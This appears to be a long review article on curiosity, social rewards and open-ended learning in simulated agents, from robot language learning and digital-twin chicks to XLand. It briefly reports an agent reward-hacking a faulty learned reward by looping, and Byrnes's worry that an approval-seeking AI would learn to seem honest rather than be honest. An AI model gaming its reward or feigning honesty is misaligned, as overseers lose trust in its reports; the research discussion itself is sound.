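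An experiment with real chicks comes closer to making this separation. Chicks that have spent a short time with a companion normally prefer it to a stranger. *Here I am, why don't you answer me?* (Loconsole and Regolin, 2023) found that four-day-old chicks still had this preference when transparent glass had kept them from touching their companion. The preference disappeared when the chicks had watched their companion move behind one-way glass, where it could not see or respond to them.

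Doyle and colleagues ran each condition only three times in both experiments, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The caregiver also followed a fixed script. It never spoke, taught the infant anything, made a game harder as the infant improved, or got bored.

### Learning commands through curiosity

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) added language to a simulated world in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, the OIST research mentioned earlier. They released it as a preprint in October 2025 and later published it in *Science Advances*. Their robot looks like a small truck with a crane and has two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera with only 16 × 16 pixels.

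In each episode the robot receives a command made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "watch magenta pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes give 180 possible commands, and the robots trained on only 60 of them. A tutor's voice also names whatever the robot has just achieved, even if it differs from the command. A robot that drives up to the green pole by mistake therefore hears "be near green pole" and can learn from the error.

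Unlike Doyle's infants, these robots received an extrinsic reward for carrying out the command. They were also rewarded for varied movement and, in some conditions, received a curiosity reward based on how much each new observation changed the robot's internal estimate of its situation. With full curiosity, the curiosity reward included surprise at what the tutor said.

After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never trained on, and robots without curiosity carried out 41%. When the robots without curiosity trained for twice as long, they reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore made the robots learn faster, but the final results were similar.

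A richer vocabulary made a larger difference. When Tinker and colleagues used a smaller set of 48 commands, again training on a third of them, the curious robots succeeded on only 29% of new commands. Each verb appeared in an average of 4 training commands instead of 10, so the robots had less opportunity to learn its meaning apart from particular objects.

The robots also made a kind of mistake seen in children, who may say "went", switch to "goed" once they learn the rule for the past tense, and later return to "went". The researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that the robot had to do one when told to do the other. Nine out of ten robots improved on the swapped commands at first, then got worse as they learned the general pattern, and finally recovered. Their average final success rate on these commands was only 51%.

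About halfway through training, the curious robots often ignored the command and did something else, such as knocking objects over. In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker points out that none of the tasks requires this and that nobody told the robots to play. The behaviour resembles play by Burghardt's criteria, since it doesn't serve the task and the robots repeated it, but knocking something over can earn a curiosity reward immediately. Tinker and colleagues describe the behaviour from video examples and give no count, so it's unclear whether knocking objects over helped the robots learn language or was just a side effect of the curiosity reward, which did help.

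The tutor is also a limited social partner, because the robot can't ask it what a word means or request an easier task. Tinker and colleagues propose adding this kind of two-way communication in future work.

### Raising chicks, fish and agents in matching worlds

A curious agent is hard to compare with a young animal when the two have had different experiences. So Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University use a game engine to recreate the enclosure from an experiment with newborn animals. They raise artificial agents in this copy, which they call a digital twin, and give them the same test as the animals.

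In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this method to study imprinting, in which a chick becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, normally its mother. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in a chamber where a screen showed a single object rocking back and forth. The researchers raised 312 agents in virtual copies of the chambers, using three kinds of intrinsic reward, and stopped all learning before the test.

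When one screen showed the familiar object and the other was blank, the chicks spent 88% of their time near the object and the agents 59%. Every chick imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. The difference was even larger when the test showed the familiar object from new angles beside an unfamiliar one, with 87% of the chicks recognising their object compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which often looked more like the original image. So curiosity and the same surroundings were not enough to make the agents learn as reliably as chicks. The study also measured attachment to an object on a screen, which is very different from attachment to a companion.

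McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, tested social preferences more directly. They raised artificial fish in groups of four, all blue or all orange, then let each fish choose between a blue shoal and an orange one. In the original experiment, real zebrafish spent about 62% of their time with the colour they had grown up with. Most of the artificial fish spent almost all of their time with the familiar colour. In an earlier version (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023, *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*), the artificial fish spent an average of 85.9% of their time with their own group. Five of the eight spent more than 90% and the other three spent 55% to 63%, even though all eight had the same learning method and the same kind of surroundings.

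The preference depended on both company and curiosity. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and cutting the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its original strength weakened the preference.

The artificial fish also learned to swim in groups. A simple rule from earlier research on zebrafish gives the probability that a fish turns towards the side with N₁ fish when there are N₂ on the other side:

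P = p N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p)/2

Here p is the share of time the fish spends following others. In real zebrafish, it rises from 0.01 at six days old to 0.54 in adults. An adult with two fish on its left and one on its right therefore turns left with a probability of 0.54 × 2/3 + 0.46/2 = 0.59. The artificial fish ended up at least as strongly attracted to each other as adult zebrafish, but they didn't follow quite the same rule. If all the other fish are on one side, the formula gives a 0.77 probability of turning towards them, whether there are three or only one. Real zebrafish did respond about equally in both cases, but the artificial fish were more likely to turn towards three fish than towards one.

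The curious fish preferred familiar companions, even though a fish of a new colour should be more interesting, because the researchers stopped them from learning before the test. During training, the other fish were probably the least predictable things in a plain white cup, so a fish raised with orange companions learned to swim towards orange shapes. Once learning stopped, the curiosity reward could no longer change this habit. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) notes that without such a cut-off, curious agents keep seeking unpredictable experiences and don't imprint.

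Many animals have early periods when they learn such preferences more easily, so stopping the learning has some biological basis. But the reward contains nothing about other fish, so an agent raised beside a flickering lamp might become attached to the lamp, as some of Pak and colleagues' agents became attached to a rocking object.

### What a body and a responsive partner add

An agent's body affects which experiences it can have. *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* argues that eyes, skin and muscles organise raw input into patterns from which a general-purpose brain can acquire specific knowledge. For example, real zebrafish have an eye on each side of the head and often swim side by side as well as in line. The artificial fish had a single front camera and tended to swim in line. McGraw and colleagues suggest that both may have been trying to keep their companions in view.

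Doyle's simulated infant had only two arms with two joints each. Newer simulations use more realistic bodies. MIMo, a widely used virtual baby, has sight, touch, balance and a sense of its joints. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) describes a version that develops from birth to 24 months, with up to 88 independent joint movements. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) reproduces real babies' recorded movements in MIMo's body to estimate what the babies saw and felt.

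Physical contact with a caregiver is a more recent addition. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) gives MIMo an adult woman who holds and caresses it. The software distinguishes her touches from the baby's touches of its own body, and can record contacts that are hard to see on video, such as those on the back of the baby's head. But the scenes replay recorded interactions, so the adult makes the same movements whatever the baby does. Doyle's caregiver, by contrast, responds to the infant but never holds it. Combining touch with responsiveness would let researchers study an infant that can learn how to get picked up.

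A responsive caregiver can also make pointing useful. Pointing doesn't move a ball, so an infant alone with objects has little to gain from it, but with a caregiver in the room it works as a request. The infant may not understand it as a request, and may have learned only that things start moving after it holds its arm out. Its world model tracks where the caregiver is and which way it is facing, but has no separate representation of what the caregiver sees, wants or believes. Doyle and colleagues suggest adding a representation of beliefs in future work.

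None of these agents had to keep a partner interested, as young rats do by taking turns at winning their play fights. The caregiver never refuses to play, so the infant loses nothing by batting the ball to itself for the rest of the episode. The agents didn't learn to hold a conversation, share or comfort anyone, and no caregiver showed approval or disapproval that might have taught them values.

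Newborn babies also start with more than curiosity. They turn towards face-like patterns and the movements of living things before they have had much chance to learn about either. Doyle's simulated infant has no built-in attraction to people, and if it were rewarded for learning progress, it would get no further reward from playing with the caregiver once it could predict all three games.

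## Which rewards make an agent attend to others?

An agent has a lasting reason to attend to others if its reward depends on what they do, receive, approve of or feel. Curiosity usually gives it a reason only until it can predict them. Researchers have tested rewards for influencing other agents, for sharing fairly and for earning a caregiver's approval. A reward for people's happiness is harder to write, because the program must first identify which of the agent's learned concepts represent people and their feelings.

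### Influence over what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. An agent's total reward at each step is αe + βc, where e is its extrinsic reward, c is its influence, and α and β set the weight of each. Its influence on one other agent is

c = Σ p(b | a) ln [p(b | a) / p(b)]

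Here a is the action the agent took, and the sum runs over every action b that the other agent might take in response. p(b | a) is the probability of b given a. p(b) is the average probability of b over the actions the agent might have taken instead, weighted by how likely it was to take each one.

Suppose an agent shouts half the time and stays quiet the other half. Its brother leaves the room with a probability of 0.9 if it shouts and 0.1 if it doesn't, so his overall probability of leaving is 0.5. A shout earns 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Staying quiet also earns about 0.37, because it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. If the brother ignored the shouting, both actions would earn 0.

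If the agent waves instead of shouting, and the brother comes over to play with the same probabilities, the reward is again 0.37. The reward depends on how much his behaviour changes, not on whether he is better off, so scaring him away earns the same reward as inviting him to play. Averaged over many steps, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which makes it a social form of empowerment.

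Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games where each apple an agent collects is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in a field some distance away. Somebody has to clean the river, but an agent earns more by staying in the field while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back in a patch stripped bare. Each agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, but the whole group loses if everybody does.

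In both games, groups trained with the influence reward eventually collected more apples than groups trained on apples alone. They also did better than agents that could observe each other's actions but had no reward for influence. In one Cleanup group, the only agent with the influence reward moved only to go after apples. A neighbour that saw it set off could infer that there was an apple out of view, and an agent cleaning the river could infer from its standing still that no apples had grown yet. This fits the formula, in which standing still can be as influential as moving.

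Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways. In a second experiment, they tried to prevent this by rewarding influence only when it came through messages. The agents sent each other symbols with no fixed meaning, and chose their movements only to earn apples, so they had no reason to respond to a useless symbol. Agents that responded to messages more often tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence. Jaques and colleagues note that this protection may fail when agents meet only once, as El and Zou's simulated customers did.

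The software in these experiments calculated influence by looking inside the other agents' networks, which isn't possible with people. In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used its predictions to estimate what they would have done if it had acted differently. It received the influence reward only for agents it could see, because its predictions about them were more accurate. This gave it a reason to stay close to others and to understand them. Agents with the influence reward again collected more apples, but the results in all three experiments come from the best settings the researchers found, with five runs each.

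### Shared payoffs, guilt and envy

A more direct way to make an agent value others' success is to add their rewards to its own:

U = r + w Σ rⱼ

where r is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is the reward of another agent j, and w is the weight on other agents' rewards. If cleaning the river costs an agent 3 apples and lets four others collect 2 more each, a selfish agent loses 3 by cleaning. With w at 0.5, it gains −3 + 0.5 × 8 = 1. Jaques and colleagues cite earlier work by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer in which training even one agent to value others' rewards could help the whole group significantly.

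An agent earns the shared reward even when others do all the work, so it may learn to contribute little. Larger groups also make it harder for the learning rule to assign credit to the agents whose actions produced the reward. The agent also needs information about everyone else's rewards, which are easy to measure when agents collect apples and much harder to measure in a conversation.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalised inequality instead. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain human behaviour in experiments about sharing money:

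U = r − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − r, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r − rⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents. The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term penalizes it for having more, which they compare to guilt. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose one of five agents has 10 apples and the others have 2 each. If the rich agent has only the guilt term, its reward is 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.6. If a poor agent has only the envy term, its reward is 2 − (5/4) × 8 = −8. Since agents pick apples at different moments, the program compares running totals in which older apples gradually count for less.

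Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river and the group collected many apples. Guilt worked only if most of the group had it, because a selfish agent could take advantage of guilty ones. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest, where agents could fine each other, one envious agent out of five was enough to stop the others from overpicking by fining those that took too many apples. This saved the apples, but each fine took 1 point from the agent imposing it and 50 from the agent receiving it, and the group lost a huge number of points.

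When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefits disappeared. An agent that picks too many apples normally suffers only much later, when the patch is bare, which makes it hard to learn from the result. The penalty for inequality arrives at once, so it may help more by warning the agent early than by promoting fairness.

Aversion to inequality is also different from concern for others. In a simpler game with two agents in separate rooms, guilty agents gave away some of their own apples. But envious agents pressed a button that removed the other agent's apples, though they gained none themselves, because this reduced the inequality.

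### Approval that lasts after the caregiver leaves

A caregiver can reward behaviour that has no natural score, such as helping, but an agent that works only for her approval will stop when she leaves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tested a way for the agent to keep going. The agent trains a second network to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the agent's action. When the caregiver is away, the prediction takes the place of the reward:

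U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the extrinsic reward, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the predicted, or internalised, reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she isn't.

In the main experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. It lost 0.045 points for each step forward, and the caregiver gave it 0.4 points when it reached a green square. A trip to a green square four steps away therefore earned the agent a net 0.22 points. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the agent lost 0.18 points on the same trip. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square, but an agent with the internalised reward kept reaching it as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

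The internalised reward also helped the agent learn in new surroundings. Some agents trained with one obstacle and then faced five after the caregiver had gone. Those that kept learning from the internalised reward did better than those that stopped learning, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this is because the reward network's task is easier than the policy's. The network only has to recognise that the caregiver would approve of an action, while the policy has to find a whole route.

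They also tested a form of helping. A boulder blocked a second character's way to the green square, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that character arrived. The agent learned to pick up the boulder and move it out of the way. It kept doing this in new grids after the caregiver had left, but only with the internalised reward.

The internalised reward is only as accurate as the agent's model of the caregiver. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward network on a twelfth of the usual data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty network scored highly, which is reward hacking even though the reward came from inside the agent.

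A caregiver can also teach the wrong lesson by approving at the wrong moment. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that praising the agent as soon as it moves the boulder would be more natural, but would teach it that moving boulders is the goal. Even the agent that learned correctly only had to predict that the caregiver would give points when the other character reached the square, without understanding that the character wanted to get there.

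### Finding another person in an unlabelled world model

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver sends the agent a number, and the software signals when the caregiver is present. A child only sees her mother's face and hears her voice, so something in the child's brain has to turn "my mother is pleased with me" into a reward.

Byrnes, who argued with Viteri about the chess player, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with random connections, and a steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is specified by genes and supplies the rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division and compares the learning subsystem to a neural network. A child's knowledge of mothers, brothers and praise is stored in the learning subsystem as connections such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Genes cannot refer to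 pattern 387294, because nothing labels it as the child's brother. A programmer faces the same difficulty, called the grounding problem, with any agent that learns its world model from scratch.

Byrnes proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and revised it in a 2026 preprint. Crude innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person". Simple predictors then learn which patterns in the cortex tend to be active when the signal is on. Later, those patterns can switch on the signal by themselves, so a child can react to the thought of her brother when he is in another room.

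The brain also has to learn from the right patterns. If someone is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, she should learn to fear spiders, not the singer. Byrnes suggests that the detector forces her attention onto the spider, and that the predictors learn mainly at those moments.

A child reads other people's feelings using a predictor trained on her own. Her brain first learns from her own experience which patterns go with being pleased or upset. When she notices her brother, her brain briefly stops attending to her own body, and the patterns for feelings change to fit him. The predictor then responds to his feelings, and the "thinking of a person" signal marks them as somebody else's. The predictor doesn't learn while it is reading his feelings.

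Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism, since a brain that has learned to predict its own pain will naturally respond to similar situations involving others. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. An ordinary learning system might also correct empathy as if it were a mistake. A child who winces when her brother falls has not been hurt herself, so if her brain kept comparing its prediction with what happened to her, it would gradually learn not to wince.

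### Sympathy and the wish to be liked

Once the brain has a signal for another person's feelings, it can turn them into a reward. Written as a formula, Byrnes's proposal is roughly

r = f × s × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, s is how important the encounter feels, and f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. Suppose a child's brother is crying, so p is −0.8. If s is 0.5 and f is 0.9, her reward is −0.36, and she has a reason to comfort him. If she sees him as an enemy and f is −0.9, his crying earns her 0.36.

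Byrnes thinks people come to see someone as a friend partly because good things happen when that person is around. An experiment described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College fits this idea. Participants came to care more about a person whose joy had become linked to rewards for the participants, and they kept caring after the rewards stopped.

The same circuit could produce a wish to be liked. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact or calls the child's name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. She therefore learns to seek situations in which people feel pleased while thinking about her. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

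| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the child |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants him to be happy | Approval: she wants him to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants him to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Sympathy can also make people avoid those who need help. If a child finds her brother's crying unpleasant, she can comfort him, but she can also look away, decide that he is fine, or start to see him as an enemy. Any of these will stop the unpleasant feeling, and looking away may take the least effort. An agent rewarded for sympathy could therefore learn to avoid others in distress. Byrnes thinks that approval partly prevents this in people, because they enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion.

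Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls his specific social circuits "much more new and speculative". He can only guess where in the brain the "thinking of a person" signal is. The evidence from animals may also have simpler explanations. For example, rats will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it, but Byrnes notes that they may just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. The theory is also harder to test because it can explain many kinds of people by changing how easily the circuit responds.

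### Could empowerment produce social motives?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks that evolution had to build in fewer social motives than Byrnes supposes. In his view, an infant's brain learns mainly by predicting what will happen, seeking information and seeking empowerment. The infant first learns to control her arms and legs. She then discovers that her parents' moods and beliefs greatly affect her life, and she tries to influence those too. A desire for status would grow out of this without being innate, but he thinks sexual attraction and altruism do depend on instincts.

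Byrnes replies that empowerment and evolutionary success sometimes conflict, as when parents give up a good deal of freedom to raise children. He also doubts that an infant could work out which actions will give her more control over the future. Even adults gain power in ways they don't understand. Someone with a quick temper may get his way because others are afraid to cross him, but he gets angry because of his personality, not because he has calculated the benefits. Byrnes therefore thinks evolution built in many specific drives, such as a fear of heights, which usually help an animal keep its options open. He says that calling the desire for status an approximation to empowerment may be correct but explains almost nothing about how the desire works.

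Cannell argues that an infant doesn't need a separate drive for each kind of control. The signal that rewards her for controlling her limbs also rewards her for influencing her parents' beliefs, because it doesn't depend on which of the two she affects.

The experiments with artificial agents give Cannell some support. Doyle's infants learned to start games without any social reward, and Jaques's agents learned to signal to each other because they were rewarded for influence. So general rewards can make an agent pay attention to others and communicate with them. But neither reward gave an agent a reason to prefer a happy partner to an unhappy one, and Cannell thinks altruism needs something more. Lidayan and colleagues found that training agents on empowerment took too much computation even in Crafter, which gives some support to Byrnes's doubt about calculating it.

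Byrnes and Cannell are closer on the grounding problem. Cannell also proposes that a crude innate detector identifies a learned concept because the two are active at the same time, and Byrnes considers this largely right. They mostly disagree about how many innate social reactions there are. Byrnes expects about 30 and guesses that Cannell expects about five.

### Writing sympathy and approval into a program

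In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers how to give these drives to a future AI that learns the way a brain does. He would include sympathy and approval but leave out schadenfreude and provocation.

The AI would first need concepts of human emotions that the reward function can recognise. Byrnes tentatively favours letting it watch a large amount of video until it forms such concepts, then having engineers find and label them inside its network. Ordinary software for detecting faces and speech could replace the brain's innate detectors. The designers would probably also have to reward the AI for paying attention to people, since it must notice their feelings to respond to them.

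Video could teach the AI sympathy but not a desire for approval, because the people on screen aren't thinking about the AI. To develop that desire, it would have to talk to real people who react to what it does. The designers could choose whose approval counts. But Byrnes expects an AI that seeks approval to learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. The weakness of sympathy is that it rewards the AI for making people feel good, even in ways they would refuse if asked.

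A simulated family would make the grounding problem easier, because the software already labels which characters are people and which of them are upset in the script. A designer could use those labels to calculate a sympathy reward, and train a network to predict it where there are no labels, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did with approval. The agent would then depend on that network to recognise distress in real people, who show it in many more ways than scripted characters do. If the network had learned only that crying means distress, the agent would have no reason to help someone who suffered quietly.

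## How can a simulated world keep producing new things to learn?

A simulated world can keep producing new things to learn if its challenges change as the agent improves. A scripted caregiver can't do this for long, because once the infant has mastered her three games, it can't learn anything more from her rewards. New challenges can come from other agents that are also learning, from a program that generates tasks, or from goals the agent sets for itself. Agents have learned skills that nobody programmed through each of these approaches, but each approach needs some test of success.

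### Novel and learnable

Open-ended learning is learning in which new and learnable challenges keep appearing, with no final task. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system from the point of view of an observer, who watches what the system produces and tries to predict what comes next. The products might be aircraft designs, game strategies or successive versions of an agent. If ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing everything up to time t, the system must meet two conditions:

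Novelty: for any t and any later T, some T′ after T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E is the average over chance events. For an observer who stops watching today, later products must eventually become harder to predict than any so far. An observer who keeps watching must be able to predict those products better.

The screen of coin tosses fails the novelty condition, because an observer who knows that the coin is fair has nothing more to discover. A television that switches randomly between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help anyone predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A program that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could never learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace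 might find nothing new in them.

No finite experiment can show that novelty will never run out, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. They count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended but narrow. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied its games played better against it, but it could only learn Go. A language model trained on a fixed set of text is not open-ended for an observer who can learn the patterns in that text. The definition doesn't require what a system produces to benefit anyone, so a program that kept inventing new kinds of fraud would qualify.

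### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

Other learning agents can supply new challenges because every improvement by one side gives the other a new problem. Researchers call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum. A well-known example is the game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019).

One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider gained 1 point per step if no hider was visible to a seeker and lost 1 point otherwise. Each seeker received the opposite score. Agents also lost 10 points for straying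 too far from the play area, but the reward didn't depend directly on boxes or ramps.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter. Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only about 10 million more games, the hiders learned to counter this by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

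Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at that point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent move itself even when it was off the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

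Agents on the same team learned to work together. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Hiders also often brought separate boxes to the building site. Curiosity alone did not produce comparable behaviour. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar arrangements moved the boxes a lot when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything the agent could observe. The researchers would therefore have had to specify what the curious agent should explore, whereas competing against opponents in hide-and-seek gave agents a reason to use the boxes.

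The hide-and-seek agents' skills transferred poorly to other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tests in the same kind of world and compared them with untrained agents and agents driven by curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tests, including one where they had to discover the right order for locking boxes. On a test that required building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse. Baker and colleagues also expected no seventh stage, so by the definition above this world was open-ended only for a while.

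### Learning from an expert

Besides solving problems that an opponent creates, an agent can learn solutions from an expert. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to learn from an expert it met during a single episode. Cultural transmission means that one individual passes knowledge to another.

The agent moved through a 3D landscape containing coloured spheres. It earned 1 point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost 1 for a mistake, but nobody told it the order, which changed every episode. With five spheres, it had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. A scripted expert that knew the order walked the route, disappearing and reappearing at random. The agent got no reward for copying the expert, so following it was useful only for scoring points.

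To measure what the agent took from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues used

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score and the three A terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout, never appears, or leaves halfway. Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that can only follow scores 20, 0 and 10, so CT is 0.75. One that follows and remembers scores 20, 0 and 20, so CT is 1. One that can work out the order alone scores 20 every time, so CT is 0.

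In a small, flat world, training went through all of these stages. The agent explored, then learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route after the expert had gone. Finally it learned to find the order by trial and error and became more efficient than the expert. Agents trained without an expert never reached this last stage. They learned to avoid the spheres altogether, because most guesses lost them points.

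Once the agent could manage alone, it stopped relying on the expert. To keep it learning from the expert, the researchers made the worlds larger, bumpier and more cluttered when the agent was using the expert well, and easier when it was struggling. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reports a final CT of 0.85 in new four-sphere worlds without obstacles, where the agent followed recordings of a person. In another test, where the correct order worked in either direction, the agent in all 1,000 trials took the direction it had been shown.

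The agent needed help to notice the expert. Without an additional training loss that made it predict where the expert was, it scored nothing. This supports Byrnes's suggestion that designers would have to make an AI pay attention to people. The agent also copied the expert's mistakes. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent kept following it after the expert had left, losing points. It had trained only with competent experts, and Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training it with unreliable ones so that it learns whom to copy.

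### Terrains that grow with the walker

Adjusting a world's difficulty is a simple way to generate tasks. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents new worlds while training agents to solve them. The paper tests the program on two-legged walkers crossing a two-dimensional landscape. A walker earned points for moving forward and lost 100 if it fell. To solve a landscape, it had to reach the far end with a score of at least 230.

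POET starts with one walker on flat ground. Once a walker scores 200 or more, the program can copy its landscape with random changes, such as wider gaps or higher stumps. It keeps a new landscape only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 there, which rules out landscapes that are much too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to landscapes unlike earlier ones. Each landscape has its own walker, but the program regularly tries the other walkers there and replaces the landscape's walker if another does better.

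In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle with its knees bent. The program moved a copy to a landscape with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. The program then tried this upright walker on the flat ground, where it replaced the shuffler. With further training the upright walker scored 349, while the shuffler scored only 309 after the same amount of training. Someone who wanted a good walker for flat ground would be unlikely to put stumps in its way, but children at play often choose obstacles like these.

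Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on landscapes that POET had invented and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a landscape with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. When the researchers prevented walkers from moving between landscapes, POET solved none of the hardest class of landscapes. But POET could vary only a few features of the ground, so it would run out of challenges once a walker could cross every possible terrain. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that this limited domain and the lack of a general measure of progress made the original method's potential hard to judge.

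### Choosing tasks the agent sometimes solves

POET's limits of 50 and 300 are a rough way to find tasks of the right difficulty. A simpler measure, called learnability, needs only the agent's success rate p:

learnability = p(1 − p)

| Success rate | Calculation | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1 × 0 | 0 |

If success earns 1 point and failure earns nothing, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The variance is zero when an agent always fails or always succeeds, because it then has no better or worse attempts to learn from.

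In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) studied several established methods meant to choose the tasks on which an agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. They found that the methods' choices in practice tracked the agent's success rate, so it spent much of its training on tasks it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues instead trained agents directly on tasks with high learnability.

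Like a reward for prediction error, the formula can favour tasks that depend on pure chance. An agent guessing coin tosses succeeds 50% of the time however much it practises, so the task always gets the highest possible score. The success rate is also only an estimate, so a useful task can look impossible. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

### A universe of games

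*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) applies task selection to multiplayer games in XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds built at DeepMind. A task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and the other players' policies. Goals are logical combinations of simple facts, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". A player can't see the others' goals and earns 1 point for every step on which its own is true. The program tries each proposed task ten times and rejects it if the agent already does well, if the agent does no better than random actions, or if random actions could succeed.

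Early in training, the agents were rewarded for alternately reaching a goal and undoing it. An agent that had put a cube on the orange floor earned its next reward for taking the cube off, then for putting it back. This encouraged the agents to keep changing things instead of standing still once they had reached a goal, and agents trained this way scored in many more kinds of task.

The final agent scored at least some points in every test task that a person could have solved, though it had never seen those tasks. It could play simple versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek. In one world with no way up to a higher level, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and used it as a ramp. About 30 minutes of extra training on hand-made tasks raised its scores by an average of 340%, while agents starting from scratch often failed completely.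 XLand therefore provides better evidence of transfer than the hide-and-seek experiment, though all the test worlds had the same objects and physics.

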